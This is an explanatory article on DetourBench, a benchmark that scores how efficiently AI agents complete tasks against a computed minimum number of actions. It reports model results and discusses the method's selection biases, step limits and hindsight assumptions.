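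In a freight task with a minimum of 20, the agent must open ten particular records before it can review three shipping plans. Committing to plan A leads to success, while committing to B or C is an irreversible failure. For successful trials,

attainment = minimum / actions taken

Claude Opus 5 passed all three trials, with an average of 21.7 actions, for an attainment of about 0.92.

A program can also start from the point where an unfinished trial stopped and calculate how many more actions it needed:

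detour = (actions taken + actions still needed − minimum) / minimum

In one trial of the freight task, DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped after 25 actions, one short of completing it. Its detour was (25 + 1 − 20)/20, or 0.30. Of the six failed trials of this task, two stopped one action short, three reached the 30-action limit with one to three actions still needed, and one committed to plan B, the wrong plan. All six count equally in a pass rate, though a shipper would care far more about the one that chose the wrong plan.

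### The same result at different cost

The researchers gave five models three trials on each of the 25 tasks, for a total of 375:

| Model | Trials passed (of 75) | Average attainment when passing | Average actions on task 3 (minimum 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72 (96.0%) | 0.890 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 (92.0%) | 0.861 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46 (61.3%) | 0.803 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 45 (60.0%) | 0.806 | 21.0 |
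| GLM-5.2 | 44 (58.7%) | 0.836 | 21.7 |

Every model passed eight of the tasks in all three trials. A pass rate can't separate the models on these tasks, but the gap in attainment between the most and least efficient model ranged from 0.074 to 0.190. The largest gap was on task 3, which involves checking software dependencies. GLM-5.2 used 6.7 more actions than necessary, reading about unrelated software and fixes that had already been ruled out. It never repeated an action or made an invalid one, so counting obvious errors would have missed the waste.

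*DetourBench* presents its result on these eight tasks as evidence that equally successful agents can differ in efficiency. The tasks don't show how often this happens, because six of the eight are software tasks and the researchers chose most of the eight after seeing how models behaved on them. If every model passed a task, the researchers generally kept it only if the models clearly differed in efficiency. The paper acknowledges this selection.

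The pass rates partly measure efficiency. Each trial had a limit of 1.5 times the minimum number of actions, rounded up, and 95 of the 99 failures happened because the agent reached it. In 47 of those, the agent was within two actions of success. If all 47 had finished, the overall pass rate would have been 86% instead of 74%. The researchers didn't try other limits.

A fixed minimum does have an advantage over a list of acceptable routes, because scoring against a list can reward an agent for taking extra steps. According to *DetourBench*, CORE measures efficiency by finding the longest acceptable route that is no longer than the agent's, then dividing that route's length by the agent's. If the acceptable routes have five and nine steps, an agent that takes eight scores 5/8, while one that takes nine scores 1. Against a fixed minimum of five, the nine-step agent scores lower than the eight-step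 agent.

### What the minimum assumes

The program that finds the minimum has access to the whole environment, while the agent has to discover it. Suppose a task has a minimum of 15 actions, and the agent twice has to find the right record among four that look alike. The minimum counts one attempt for each search, but opening the records at random takes 2.5 on average. An agent that does everything else perfectly will therefore use about 18 actions, for an attainment of 0.83. So unavoidable searching could account for much of the gap between the averages of 0.80 to 0.89 and a perfect 1.

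The researchers reply that their minimum can't skip any required evidence, because the final action is unavailable until the agent has opened the necessary records. The all-knowing program's only advantage is choosing correctly between lookalikes. They don't correct for this advantage. They say that the measure compares agents against perfect hindsight and doesn't prove that any particular action was unreasonable.

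In one of their own experiments, on 40 pairs of separate, smaller tasks, they removed one sentence that told the agent about a useful view of the records. The view was still available, so the minimum didn't change. Averaged over four models, use of the view fell by 63 percentage points and success by 41. Among pairs of trials that succeeded both with and without the sentence, attainment fell from 0.763 to 0.637. An efficiency score therefore partly reflects how clearly the environment describes what the agent can do.

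The minimum also depends on what the task's author declared necessary. The researchers deleted each of the 314 items on the shortest routes, one at a time, and 309 of the deletions made the task impossible, but this follows largely from the prerequisites they had written. For four tasks, they also checked whether changing the facts changed the correct decision. In a customs task, moving a shipment's date from April to June 1993 raised the duty from 5.3% to 20%. The other 21 tasks had no such check, so they may require an agent to open a record that a competent person wouldn't need.

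The shortest route isn't always the best one. DetourBench counts rereading a patient's record before approving a prescription as waste, though a clinic might want the agent to do it. It also weights every action equally, whether the action takes a second or an hour.

### Which real tasks fit

GroundEval's approach suits work in which software records everything the agent reads, access permissions are explicit, and the company knows where a document would be if it existed. This includes checking whether somebody filed an incident report or answering questions from customer records that only some employees may see. The approach is much less suited to work that depends on phone calls or unrecorded conversations, because code can't check evidence that never appears in the trajectory.

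An exact minimum also requires the evaluator to know every possible action and its effect, and the environment must not change on its own. Fixed procedures over a limited set of records, such as replacing a bank card, reviewing a prescription refill or choosing a safe software version, can meet these conditions. Even then, the search can grow very quickly. If an agent can choose whether to open each of 40 records, there are about a trillion possible combinations (2⁴⁰). Open-ended programming, web research and conversations with customers don't have a complete list of actions to search.

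For those tasks, an evaluator can use the shortest successful trial so far as a provisional standard. The task can be done in that many actions, though a later agent may find a shorter route. The evaluator can also write a few rules about the actions that would do the most harm, basing each rule on a sentence in the policy. These rules won't catch every bad trajectory, but anyone who disagrees with a rule can check it against the policy.
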